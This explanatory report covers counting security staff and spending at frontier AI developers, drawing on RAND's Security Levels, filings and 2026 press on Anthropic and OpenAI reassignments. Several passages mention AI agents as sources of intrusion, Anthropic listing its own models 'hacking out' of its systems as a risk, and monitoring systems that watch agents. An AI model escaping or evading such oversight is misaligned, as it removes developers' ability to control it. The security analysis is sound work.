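# Security staff and spending at frontier AI developers: what the public evidence shows

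## What do security staff and spending at an AI developer protect?

Security staff at an artificial intelligence (AI) company protect its systems, premises, data and models from theft, intrusion and sabotage. Security spending covers their pay and the tools, outside services, facilities and computing that the work requires. Both matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their models are attractive to steal because they cost a great deal to build and little to run, and some could do serious harm if malicious people obtained them. No frontier developer appears to publish a regular, audited count of its security staff or a security budget. The public evidence is scattered across sources such as company statements, stock-market filings, job advertisements and the recollections of former employees.

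### What there is to steal or damage

A developer's most concentrated asset is a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains that weights matter because they are the product of the computing power, data and unpublished methods that go into training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the computing cost of using such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those models are now several generations old, but this difference in cost is the reason to steal weights, because a thief pays to run the model without paying to train it. Besides computing power, the thief needs only the model's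 architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and may be able to work that out from the weights.

Someone who steals a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, describes in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* how his research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. Developers cannot recall weights once they leak. By mid-2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

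Model weights run to terabytes, which helps the defender because a company can watch for a transfer that large or block it. Most people who work with a model also need only its answers, not the file itself, so a company can keep the file on a few servers behind narrow interfaces.

AI developers also protect algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Such a method may be recorded in code, documents and chat messages as well as known to researchers, and some methods are short enough to pass on in a conversation. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method doesn't give the thief a working model right away, but it can improve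 every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

Staff figures are hard to interpret without knowing what a developer is trying to protect. Guarding model weights, which are a large file on a few servers, is mostly an engineering job. Guarding what researchers know takes vetting, access rules, and staff who watch for insider leaks. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about leaks through people, including employees who let something slip at a conference or over a drink. A developer that wants to protect only its weights could therefore manage with a different and perhaps smaller team than one that also wants to keep its methods secret.

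The third asset is customer data. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, its prospectus, which describes the company's business and risks for investors, warns that hackers could reach users' personal data as well as information about the company's finances, models and other intellectual property. Any large online service has to protect users' data, and a security team at an AI developer spends part of its time on this work.

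Security staff and spending also protect the training systems, which include the data centres, the code and the tools that gather data and turn it into a model. An intruder can steal from these systems, corrupt the training data or halt the work. Ladish's list of what a laboratory must defend also includes developers' own machines, email and shared documents, the code repository, the customer interfaces and the many outside software libraries on which everything else depends. RAND deliberately limited its 2024 report to the theft of weights and left out sabotage, so a developer could score well on RAND's scale and still have much left to protect.

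### Attackers and the five Security Levels

Criminals are the most visible attackers. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$, which Ladish describes as not far from a group of teenagers, broke into the chip designer Nvidia and stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. The group got in by deceiving people, without advanced tools. Competitors, or industrial spies working for them, have an interest in algorithmic secrets. Insiders already have the access that outside attackers need. Anthropic's prospectus, as CBS News reports, warns that applicants might take a job under a false identity and that outsiders might pressure employees. States can spend the most, and RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends the equivalent of $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Since 2026 developers have also had to treat their own AI agents as a possible source of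 intrusions. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of autonomy leading to unintended results.

These groups overlap, since a state can plant an employee and a competitor can pay a criminal. RAND therefore sorts attackers by their means, not their motives. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, eight of them senior security staff at frontier companies, to define five classes of attacker and five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop the class with the same number.

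| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough means behind one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers on opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access |
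| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources |

The largest attacker budget in the table is a million times the smallest, so whether a company spends enough on security depends on which attacker it needs to stop. RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers they are meant to stop, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim this.

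The sums in the scale are what an attacker can spend on a single operation. A state that built its tools years ago pays far less for its next attack than the tools cost to develop, so comparing a developer's budget with the attacker's does not show who would win. The levels describe the protection of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, with the same five attackers, and note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods.

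### Inputs and outcomes

Staffing and spending figures measure what a company puts into security, but customers, investors and governments want to know which attacks it stopped and which succeeded. Outsiders can rarely find out. A failed attack leaves traces in the company's own logs, and a successful one may leave no public trace, particularly if a state carried it out. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states they knew of had never become public. Ladish makes the same point from leaked US National Security Agency records, noting that most names on the agency's target lists never appear in public disclosures. A company with no publicly known breaches may therefore be well defended, or it may have suffered thefts that went unnoticed.

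A published Security Level would be useful partial evidence, but the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that the frontier laboratories' levels are not public and offers a personal estimate instead. Even with full access, a laboratory's level is hard to judge. RAND calls deciding which real systems meet a given set of requirements challenging and "even controversial".

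Outsiders can count inputs such as security staff because companies advertise security jobs and usually announce a new head of security. But these inputs only loosely predict security outcomes. RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. One reason is that effort in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent software defences do not stop a bribed employee or protect an unguarded copy of the weights. A headcount does not show where the gaps are. Companies also often hire after an incident, so a growing security team can reflect a past failure.

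Low figures are more informative than high ones. A team of five, however good, cannot watch systems around the clock, vet new employees and test the company's defences all at once. A team of several hundred might do all of that well or badly.

### Why the figures are scarce

AI developers do not have to publish their security headcount or spending. Companies report costs under broad headings such as research and development or general administration, which include security engineers' pay. Since 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risk and to report serious incidents, but not to give a security headcount or budget. Even very detailed accounts can omit what a company spends on security. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) cites Anthropic's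 amended filing of November 2026, which reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and about $895.4 billion in commitments to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Some of that money presumably buys security, because the price of a data centre includes its guards, locks and access controls, but the company does not have to disclose how much.

Companies also fear that disclosure would help attackers. RAND accepts that a developer's threat models and security plans contain information the developer cannot responsibly share. But it adds that when a theft could harm people outside the company, secrecy is a problem because policymakers cannot judge whether the precautions are adequate. The fear is reasonable for details of a defence, such as which software a company uses or how many people are on duty at night. It is a weaker reason to withhold yearly totals for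 staff or spending, since an attacker gains little from knowing whether a department has two hundred members or three hundred. A very low total might invite attacks, however, and would embarrass the company, which may partly explain why companies do not publish these figures.

The third reason is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private until 2026, and none of them had to publish a prospectus or audited accounts. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states that the company's shares had no public market before the offering, and trading began on 19 November. Regular financial reporting by these companies is only months old, which is too recent to show a trend.

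### The developers

How much we can learn from a security staffing or spending figure depends on the kind of company that releases it. OpenAI and Anthropic are stand-alone American companies whose business is building and selling AI models, so a company-wide figure for either one directly describes a frontier developer.

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI belong to larger groups. Google's parent, Alphabet, also runs a search engine and a cloud business, Meta runs social networks, and xAI's parent, SpaceX, launches rockets and satellites. Each group's central security department protects these businesses as well as the AI laboratory. A count of the group's security staff therefore overstates how many protect the laboratory, while a count of the laboratory's own security staff leaves out the central staff who guard its networks and buildings. Alphabet and Meta have published accounts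 for many years, but those accounts cover each group as a whole.

The leading Chinese developers differ in the same way. DeepSeek is a specialist AI company, while Alibaba makes its Qwen models inside a large e-commerce and cloud group. Several of them publish the weights of their strongest models, as Meta has done with some of its own. RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. At a developer that publishes its weights, security staff focus less on finished weights and more on customer data, training systems, unpublished methods and unreleased models, so the developer may have a smaller security team than a closed one without being more careless.

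## Who counts as security staff?

The number of security staff at a developer depends first on which jobs the person counting includes. Some employees spend all their time keeping intruders out, and others do so for part of the week. Others work on making AI models safe, which companies often report together with security. Three counts cover most uses of the term:

- The narrow count includes only core security staff, the people whose whole job is protecting the company from theft, intrusion or sabotage.
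- The middle count adds security-adjacent staff, a phrase Anthropic has also used. These are people outside the security department who do substantial security work, such as infrastructure engineers who harden servers.
- The broad count adds people who work on the safety of the models, and reassigned staff, whom the company has moved to security for a limited or unstated time. It is about as wide as "safety and security" in a company announcement.

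The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the US government's standard vocabulary for cybersecurity work, the NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity. NIST's *NICE Framework* poster (2025) lists 41 work roles in five categories, and *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) adds a role for supply-chain risk. The roles include incident response and insider threat analysis, but also database administration, technical support and legal advice. Counting roles does not give a headcount because, as NIST's *Occupations, Jobs, and Work Roles* explains, one job may cover several roles or only part of one. The framework is useful for checking whether a count has left out a kind of work, but it sets no threshold for how much security work makes someone a member of the security staff, and it has no role for guards or for researchers who study a model's behaviour.

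### Core security work

The narrow count includes corporate IT security staff, who protect laptops, email and employee accounts. The rest of the IT department is harder to classify, since the person who sets up a new employee's laptop also installs its protections. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for job candidates written in the company's voice but hosted outside its website, lists "IT & Corporate" alongside the security teams. If the help desk reports to the head of security, a count of the security department will include people the narrow count should leave out.

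Cloud and infrastructure security staff decide which people and programs can reach the servers that hold model weights, and limit how far an intruder could move between servers. Detection and response staff search activity logs for signs of an attack and investigate what they find. Few people would dispute that both groups belong in the narrow count.

Insider-risk staff look for employees who steal or leak information, and they belong in the narrow count too. They are easy to miss because companies put them in different teams. NIST gives insider threat analysis its own role, while the Anthropic guide assigns insider threats to the team that also responds to outside attacks. Someone searching job titles for "insider risk" would miss that team.

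The narrow count includes physical security staff on the company's payroll because they protect premises. People who take "security" to mean cybersecurity leave them out. An Anthropic advertisement on the job board Monster describes a function that covers executive protection, investigations, and travel and event security. The function also covers environmental health and safety, which deals with workplace accidents and hazards and belongs in none of the three counts.

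Product security staff look for flaws in the applications and interfaces that customers use. The narrow count includes them, but not the engineers who build login pages or administrator controls as ordinary product features. NIST's "Secure Software Development" role is much broader and may apply to software engineers in general, in which case most of a developer's technical staff would count.

Offensive testers attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, so they belong in the narrow count. They are usually called the red team, but AI developers also use "red-teaming" for attempts to make a model give dangerous answers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met a goal for "world-class internal red-teaming", which referred to testing the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. People who do this kind of testing belong only in the broad count.

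### Security work outside the core

Compliance staff collect the evidence that auditors and customers ask for and check that the company follows its own rules. The Anthropic guide lists them with the security teams, and controls arguably weaken when nobody checks them. But much of their work is documentation, and some of it concerns privacy law. The middle count includes them, but the narrow count does not.

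Security engineers inside research teams are harder to place. They may build sandboxes, the isolated environments where models train and are tested, or restrict who can copy a training run. Engineers who do this full time are core staff, but the company probably lists them under research. Many others combine this work with ordinary research engineering. Outsiders can rarely tell the two groups apart, so it is safer to put them all in the middle count.

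Infrastructure engineers and system administrators also belong in the middle count if security takes up a substantial part of their time. Without that condition, the count could include every engineer at Anthropic, because the Anthropic guide says the company wants each of them to be a "security champion". Full-time equivalents (FTEs) are a better measure. For example, four engineers who each spend a quarter of their time on security add up to one FTE. However, outsiders could calculate FTEs only if companies recorded how engineers spend their time and the records were available to them.

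### Security and safety

Safety staff, unlike security staff, protect people outside the company from what the models do, so hiring more of them does not necessarily make the model weights harder to steal. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, defines security as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models, safeguards as preventing dangerous use of them, and alignment as ensuring that the models do not cause harm of their own accord.

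Misuse safeguards staff build the filters and rules that stop customers from using a model for purposes such as weapons or fraud. At Anthropic, the Safeguards organisation also builds deployment infrastructure and maintains user policies. Only the broad count includes these people, but job labels often don't make the difference clear. For example, *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's monitoring site, reports that Anthropic was hiring 32 "AI safety and security specialists" to prevent misuse of its models.

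Abuse investigators trace customers who use the models for crime or espionage. There is a stronger case for counting them as security staff, because they need the same skills as detection and response staff and may pursue the same state-backed groups. But the people they pursue use the service, often through an ordinary account, rather than breaking into the company. The broad count includes abuse investigators, but the middle count does not.

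Monitoring staff build and run the systems that watch what AI agents do. Since the incidents of summer 2026, the distinction between security and safety has been least clear for this group. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the company's own models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" alongside weight theft among the risks it must now contend with. The company's roadmap also includes plans for central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Engineers who build such a system work on both security and alignment, so there is a good case for moving them into the middle count. Alignment researchers who study how training shapes a model's behaviour belong only in the broad count.

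Companies sometimes publish a single figure for all of this. On 1 December 2026, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The report does not break the number down by area, so it belongs only in the broad count.

### Cybersecurity products

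Some developers now sell security tools, and the people who develop and sell them belong in none of the three counts. In October 2026 OpenAI hired a sales executive from SpaceX to lead sales for its cybersecurity business. *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (Arroyo, 2026) reports that he described the move as joining the "cyber team". A search of professional profiles for "cyber" at OpenAI would find him along with the people who defend the company's network. Spending figures can mix the two in the same way. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announces a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for outside organisations, which is not spending on OpenAI's own defence.

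Engineers who build a security tool that the company both sells and uses are a borderline case. Their work improves the company's defences, but the company would still employ them if it used a competitor's tool itself. Excluding them limits the count to people whose job is to protect the company.

### Reassigned staff

A count of reassigned staff measures a temporary effort and can be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic announced on 31 August 2026 that it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy". The wider effort had begun in early April. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company "is seconding" 150 engineers "to focus primarily on security". The article left out reliability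 and privacy, and described a largely finished move as current.

Adding reassigned staff to a core figure can also count people twice. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* says the company mobilised more than 250 people from its Security, Applied and Research groups for a security sprint. An unknown number of them were already security staff. Reassigned staff are therefore best reported on a separate line, with start and end dates, and included in the broad count only while the reassignment lasts.

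### Work that no headcount includes

Total headcount means employees, so even the broad count omits people who protect a developer but work for someone else. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, says the NICE framework describes security work "regardless of where or for whom the work is performed". By that standard, a headcount misses four groups:

- Contractors may do the same work as employees, sometimes for years, on another firm's payroll.
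- Guards often work for a specialist firm. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness.
- Managed security services watch many clients' systems from a shared centre, often at night, so no fixed number of their staff belongs to any one client.
- Cloud providers guard the buildings, maintain the machines and secure the underlying software on which a developer rents computing.

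The cloud providers' share is probably the largest of these for a developer that rents most of its computers, but the developer's own staff can take over some of that work. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, explaining that both matter more as it builds its own sites and runs more of its own machines. A developer that does this may need to hire people for work that its cloud provider used to do, which would raise its security headcount without improving protection.

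### One company counted three ways

Consider an invented company with 5,000 employees. Every figure in this table is invented and describes no real developer.

| Team | Staff | First count to include it |
|---|---:|---|
| Corporate IT security | 15 | Narrow |
| Cloud and infrastructure security | 35 | Narrow |
| Detection and response | 25 | Narrow |
| Insider risk | 5 | Narrow |
| Physical security | 15 | Narrow |
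| Product security | 20 | Narrow |
| Offensive testing | 10 | Narrow |
| Compliance | 15 | Middle |
| Security engineers in research teams | 30 | Middle |
| Infrastructure engineers and administrators with substantial security work | 80 | Middle |
| Misuse safeguards | 120 | Broad |
| Abuse investigation | 50 | Broad |
| Alignment and monitoring | 130 | Broad |
| Product engineers reassigned for three months | 100 | Broad |
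| Cybersecurity products and sales | 60 | None |

The narrow count gives 125 people, a security share (security staff divided by total headcount) of 2.5%. The middle count gives 250 people, or 5%, and the broad count gives 650, or 13%. The share under the broad count is more than five times the share under the narrow count, although the company's staff and protections are the same.

Smaller counting choices also change the result. If the research-team engineers spend half their time on security and the infrastructure engineers a quarter, the middle count falls from 250 people to 175 full-time equivalents, or 3.5%. When the reassigned engineers return to their products after three months, the broad share drops to 11%. If the company also pays an outside firm to staff ten guard posts around the clock, all of the counts leave out about 42 guards. Putting those guards on the payroll would raise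 the narrow count by a third.

A company's statement that "13% of our staff work on safety and security" and an outsider's estimate of 2.5% could both be correct if they define that work differently. Two companies' percentages are comparable only if both use the same definition.

### AI agents and the meaning of a headcount

Even a carefully defined headcount is a weaker measure of a company's security work than it used to be, because AI agents now do part of that work. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that AI triages almost all of the company's initial security alerts before people become involved. Triage, which means separating false alarms from alerts that need attention, has traditionally occupied many of the junior analysts in a security team. Brockman says that OpenAI increasingly connects alerts to limited automatic responses and leaves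 the highest-impact decisions to people. He does not say how many alerts there are or how often the AI wrongly dismisses one, so his statement does not show how well the AI does this work.

Agents also repair code. OpenAI says its coding agent Codex wrote all the fixes during the company's security sprint, while people moved towards setting limits, handling exceptions and checking results. The company says it had to reverse only 0.53% of the fixes, but that figure comes from a page promoting OpenAI's security tools, and no outsider appears to have checked it. Agents have also taken over some safety work. Anthropic compared an automated system with people who had tried to defeat its biological-weapons filters for cash rewards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the people took weeks or months.

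AI also creates work for security staff. Agents find flaws much faster than people did, and Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Anthropic guide describes the company's own agents, which need accounts, permissions and supervision, as a new kind of identity for its security engineers to manage. OpenAI's sprint needed more than 250 people even though an agent wrote the fixes. The net effect on staffing needs is unclear and may differ between teams. Alert triage probably needs fewer people per alert, while work on access and containment may need more.

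Automation makes headcounts hardest to compare over time. If a developer had 100 core staff in both 2023 and 2026, the later team could be handling many times as many alerts and fixes, or facing a much larger task. Automation also weakens the rule that a very small team cannot watch systems around the clock, since AI agents can monitor them overnight and wake an engineer when something looks serious. Part of the cost then moves from salaries to computing, so security spending could rise while headcount stayed flat.

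## How many security staff have the companies reported?

The clearest figure from a frontier developer comes from Anthropic, which wrote in May 2024 that "around 8% of all Anthropic employees are now working on security-adjacent areas". The 2026 figures count people whom Anthropic and OpenAI moved to security, usually together with other work. They leave out most of the people who were already working on security, and none of them gives the size of a security department.

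### Anthropic's 8% in 2024

Anthropic gave the 8% share in a progress report on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it first published in September 2023. The company was preparing for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of safeguards for models more dangerous than the ones it then had. The security part of ASL-3 should prevent thieves without state backing from stealing model weights, but Anthropic said the standard would not be enough for models that could significantly help states or the groups they support. The 8% was therefore what Anthropic needed to prepare for an intermediate level of protection. The company called it "a surge of effort" and expected the share to grow as models became more valuable to attackers.

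It isn't clear who belongs to the 8%. It probably includes the security team, because the sentence is about scaling up the company's whole security programme, although "security-adjacent" would literally exclude that team. The 8% is probably close to the middle count. Much of the work Anthropic described would have needed people outside the security team. For example, the company was introducing controls that require a second person to approve an employee's access to sensitive systems and that end the access after a set time. It also expected ASL-3 to change every aspect of employees' daily work, and its security team was spending a lot of time with researchers to fit the new controls into their tools.

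The 8% could also include the Trust and Safety and Alignment Science teams, which were developing ASL-3 alongside the security team. ASL-3 covers misuse of models as well as theft. If Anthropic counted those teams, the 8% is closer to the broad count, and the share of people protecting the company itself was below 8%.

The phrase "working on" also leaves unclear how much time these people spent on security. If half of them did it full time and the other half spent half their week on it, their work would amount to 6% of the workforce in full-time equivalents. Anthropic also gave no total headcount alongside the share, so it did not reveal the number of people. At a company of 500, 8% is 40 people, and at a company of 800 it is 64.

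Even so, the 8% is useful because it describes how one frontier developer actually staffed security in 2024, whereas the staffing expectation in Anthropic's policy describes what a level of security should require. The company itself reported the figure, which is a share of its whole workforce and uses a broad definition of security.

### Applying the share to today's Anthropic

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi, which cites page 228 of the company's prospectus. The newsletter also reports revenue of $35 billion over the previous twelve months, or $6.6 million per employee, which is consistent with that headcount.

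Multiplying the two figures is simple:

0.08 × 5,300 = 424 people

"Around 8%" could be anything from 7.5% to 8.5%, which would give 398 to 451 people. This range covers only the rounding, which is a smaller problem than the mismatch in dates. The calculation applies a share from May 2024 to a headcount from September 2026, and so assumes that the share stayed the same while the company grew.

A security team does not have to grow at the same rate as the company. Some of its work depends on the number of employees, because each new person needs an account, a laptop and perhaps a background check. Other work hardly depends on it, since somebody has to watch the systems at night whether the company has 500 employees or 5,000. If *F* is the number of security staff a company needs at any size, *v* is the number it needs per employee, and *N* is its total headcount, then:

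security staff = *F* + *v* × *N*

security share = *F* / *N* + *v*

As *N* grows, *F* / *N* shrinks, so the share falls even though the team gets bigger. For example, a hypothetical company might need 25 security staff at any size, plus three for every 100 employees. With 500 employees, it would need 40 security staff, or 8%. With 5,300 employees, it would need 184, or 3.5%. Someone who assumed the share had stayed at 8% would overestimate the team's size by more than a factor of two.

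The formula leaves out the size of the task, which can raise the security share. A developer's access and monitoring work also depends on how many servers and AI agents it runs and how badly attackers want its models, all of which can grow faster than its staff. Depending on what drives the work, the invented company could go from 40 security staff to 184, or to 636 if their share rose to 12%.

Anthropic's security share could have risen or fallen since 2024. Its models have become much more valuable to attackers, and the company expected the share to grow if that happened. But the 2024 share followed a surge, and some of the people in it may have gone back to other work. Fast-growing companies also hire salespeople and support staff, which lowers the security share even if the security team doesn't shrink. AI agents now do some of the work that junior security analysts used to do. It is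 hard to say which of these effects is larger without a newer figure from the company.

OpenAI's growth shows how quickly a figure for the share of a developer's staff who work on security can go out of date. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era* (2024), the company had 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 about a year later. A developer that grew at the same rate and started with 8% of its staff in security would have had to expand its security team from 62 people to 136 to keep that share. If it had hired 30 security staff, an increase of almost half, the share would have fallen to 5.4%.

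### Anthropic's reassignments in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic twice moved large numbers of employees to protective work. Its security team directed the first effort, which began in April. Anthropic gave a number only for the product engineers it redirected, about 150. Researchers also moved from pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model) and reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards good answers) to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

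The figure of 150 leaves out the researchers, so it undercounts the people who took part. It may also overcount the product engineers who moved to security, because some may have worked mainly on privacy or on reliability (keeping services running). Anthropic did not break the group down. Some tasks probably served more than one purpose. For example, retiring an old shared service can remove both a way in for intruders and a source of breakdowns.

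Anthropic says that during the effort it reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, and tightened the isolation of its workloads. Infrastructure engineers often do this kind of work, and much of the protection remains after they leave. Having fewer people work on security after such an effort therefore does not necessarily reduce protection, provided that somebody maintains the new controls.

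Most teams had met their exit criteria by early summer, but Anthropic did not say how many of the 150 engineers had returned to their previous work or whether any had moved to security permanently.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the second transfer of staff in a 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models for users). More than 100 others are now following them, including some senior technical team leaders.

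Mathur's report does not give the number of people assigned to each of the four areas, but the first group's previous teams are a weak clue. Inference engineers know the machines that hold and run the weights, so they would be a natural choice to work on the highly restricted computing clusters that Anthropic has set up for its most sensitive models. Reinforcement learning staff may be more useful for improving the training environments, which is mainly alignment work. If Anthropic assigned people this way, a large part of the group, and perhaps most of it, went to work that does not make the weights harder to steal.

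Press accounts of the essay label the group differently. Mathur's headline refers to "safety work", although the article lists security separately. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* (2026) describes the additional employees as technical and their new projects first as "safety and security" and then as "safety-related". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) mentions safety, security and alignment but gives no number. Someone who read only one of these accounts could count the same 100 people as security staff or leave them out.

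None of the three accounts includes a return date or exit criteria like those from the spring. Anthropic has delayed its next training run until January, and Scripps News reports that the extra six weeks are for staffing and technical changes. Some people may return to model training when the run starts, but that is only a guess based on the schedule.

### OpenAI's reassignments in 2026

In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (2026), a Reuters report. He had recently taken charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. The reassignment is the largest reported staff move at OpenAI and the hardest to convert into a headcount.

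This figure comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, so it is weaker evidence than a company statement. The report includes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann, who said the company "invests heavily in its security program". Her quoted remarks do not confirm the quarter or give the size of the security team.

We also don't know how many production engineers OpenAI has. The term usually refers to the engineers who keep live services running, who are only some of a company's software engineers, but companies use it differently. A quarter would be 50 people if OpenAI had 200 production engineers, and 250 if it had 1,000. The report does not describe the move as temporary or permanent, and it gives no date for the engineers' return.

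OpenAI says it mobilised more than 250 people for its security sprint, which it describes as part of an internal "code red" covering hundreds of systems. This number is better evidence than the quarter because the company published it, but it counts people who took part in the sprint, including existing security staff. It may count someone who joined for a few days the same as someone who worked on the sprint for weeks.

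The two OpenAI figures may also overlap, because production engineers who moved to security in August could have taken part in the sprint.

On 2 November, OpenAI announced in *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* that it would bring in new researchers and outside security partners to work with its own teams. Researchers from one partner, Cathedral, will use OpenAI's models to test its defences. OpenAI's headcount will not include these researchers, so it will leave out a growing part of the company's security work if sprints become routine.

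The 250 sprint participants would be about 15% of OpenAI's 1,700 employees in late 2024, but the company has almost certainly grown since then. They would be 5% of a workforce of 5,000 and 2.5% of a workforce of 10,000. Calculating the actual share would require OpenAI's headcount at the time of the sprint, and the result would still be the share of staff who took part in the sprint, not the share who work in security.

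### Why the reassignments do not add up to a headcount

Adding up Anthropic's three figures for 2026 does not give the share of its staff who work on security. With "dozens" counted as 24, the minimum, the total is 150 + 24 + 100 = 274 people, or 5.2% of 5,300. But many of the 150 had probably returned to product work before the second movement began, and the same person could have taken part in both. Some of the 274 worked on reliability, privacy or alignment. The sum also leaves out everyone who was already on the security team.

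The significance of a reassignment depends heavily on the size of the existing team. Adding 150 people to a team of 50 would quadruple it, while adding them to a team of 424, the size implied by the 2024 share, would enlarge it by about a third. Anthropic's announcement is consistent with either size.

How much work reassigned staff contribute depends on how long they stay as well as how many there are. Person-years account for both, with one person-year being one person working full time for a year. If all 150 engineers worked full time on the spring effort for three months, they contributed about 38 person-years. The 100 people in the November announcement have no return date, and would contribute about 12 person-years if they stay for six weeks or 100 if they stay for a year. If OpenAI's 250 participants worked full time on the sprint for four weeks, they contributed about 19. These durations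 are assumptions, apart from Anthropic's rough dates for the spring, but they show that the largest group may have done less work than a much smaller one.

The reassignments are some evidence about whether the permanent teams were large enough. Anthropic said it began the April effort because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and the security team apparently could not close that gap quickly enough alone. The team could have been too small for some time. The work could also have been a one-off backlog caused by AI models suddenly getting better at hacking, in which case borrowing engineers for a few months was more sensible than hiring permanent staff. The November reassignments make the second explanation somewhat less convincing, because Anthropic again needed people from other teams only months after most of the first groups had met their exit criteria. But the November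 group also went to alignment, monitoring and safeguards, so the move may reflect shortages there.

### The reported figures

The table covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, but security heads at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI may have given figures in interviews, talks or testimony. Such a figure would be useful only if it were clear whether it covered the AI lab or the whole corporate group.

| Developer | Figure | Date | Whom it counts | Source |
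|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Around 8% of employees | May 2024 | People in "security-adjacent areas", without a list of teams | Anthropic's progress report on its RSP |
| Anthropic | Roughly 150 | From early April 2026; most teams had met their exit criteria by early summer | Product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Dozens | Before 30 November 2026 | Technical employees moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Mathur, citing Amodei |
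| Anthropic | More than 100 | Announced 30 November 2026; no return date reported | Additional employees moved to the same four areas | Mathur and Entrepreneur, citing Amodei |
| OpenAI | A quarter of production engineers | August 2026; no return date reported | Engineers moved to improve security infrastructure | The Indian Express, citing one unnamed person |
| OpenAI | More than 250 | 2026 | Participants in a security sprint, including existing security staff | OpenAI |
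| Anthropic | About 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | Total headcount | thezvi, citing the prospectus |
| OpenAI | 770 | November 2023 | Total headcount | Obsolete |
| OpenAI | 1,700 | Late 2024 | Total headcount | Obsolete |

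## What do company accounts show about security spending?

Company accounts do not show how much any stand-alone frontier developer spends on security. Anthropic's published accounts are the most detailed, and they put a ceiling of about $8 billion on most of its security spending in the first half of 2026. The true amount is probably a small fraction of that. The accounts also leave out the time a developer loses when it postpones work until its defences are ready, which is one of the largest burdens of security.

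### Where security costs sit in the accounts

A company's income statement starts with revenue and subtracts operating costs, the costs of running the business. What remains is the operating profit or loss. American technology companies usually sort operating costs by purpose under four headings, and security work can fall under any of them:

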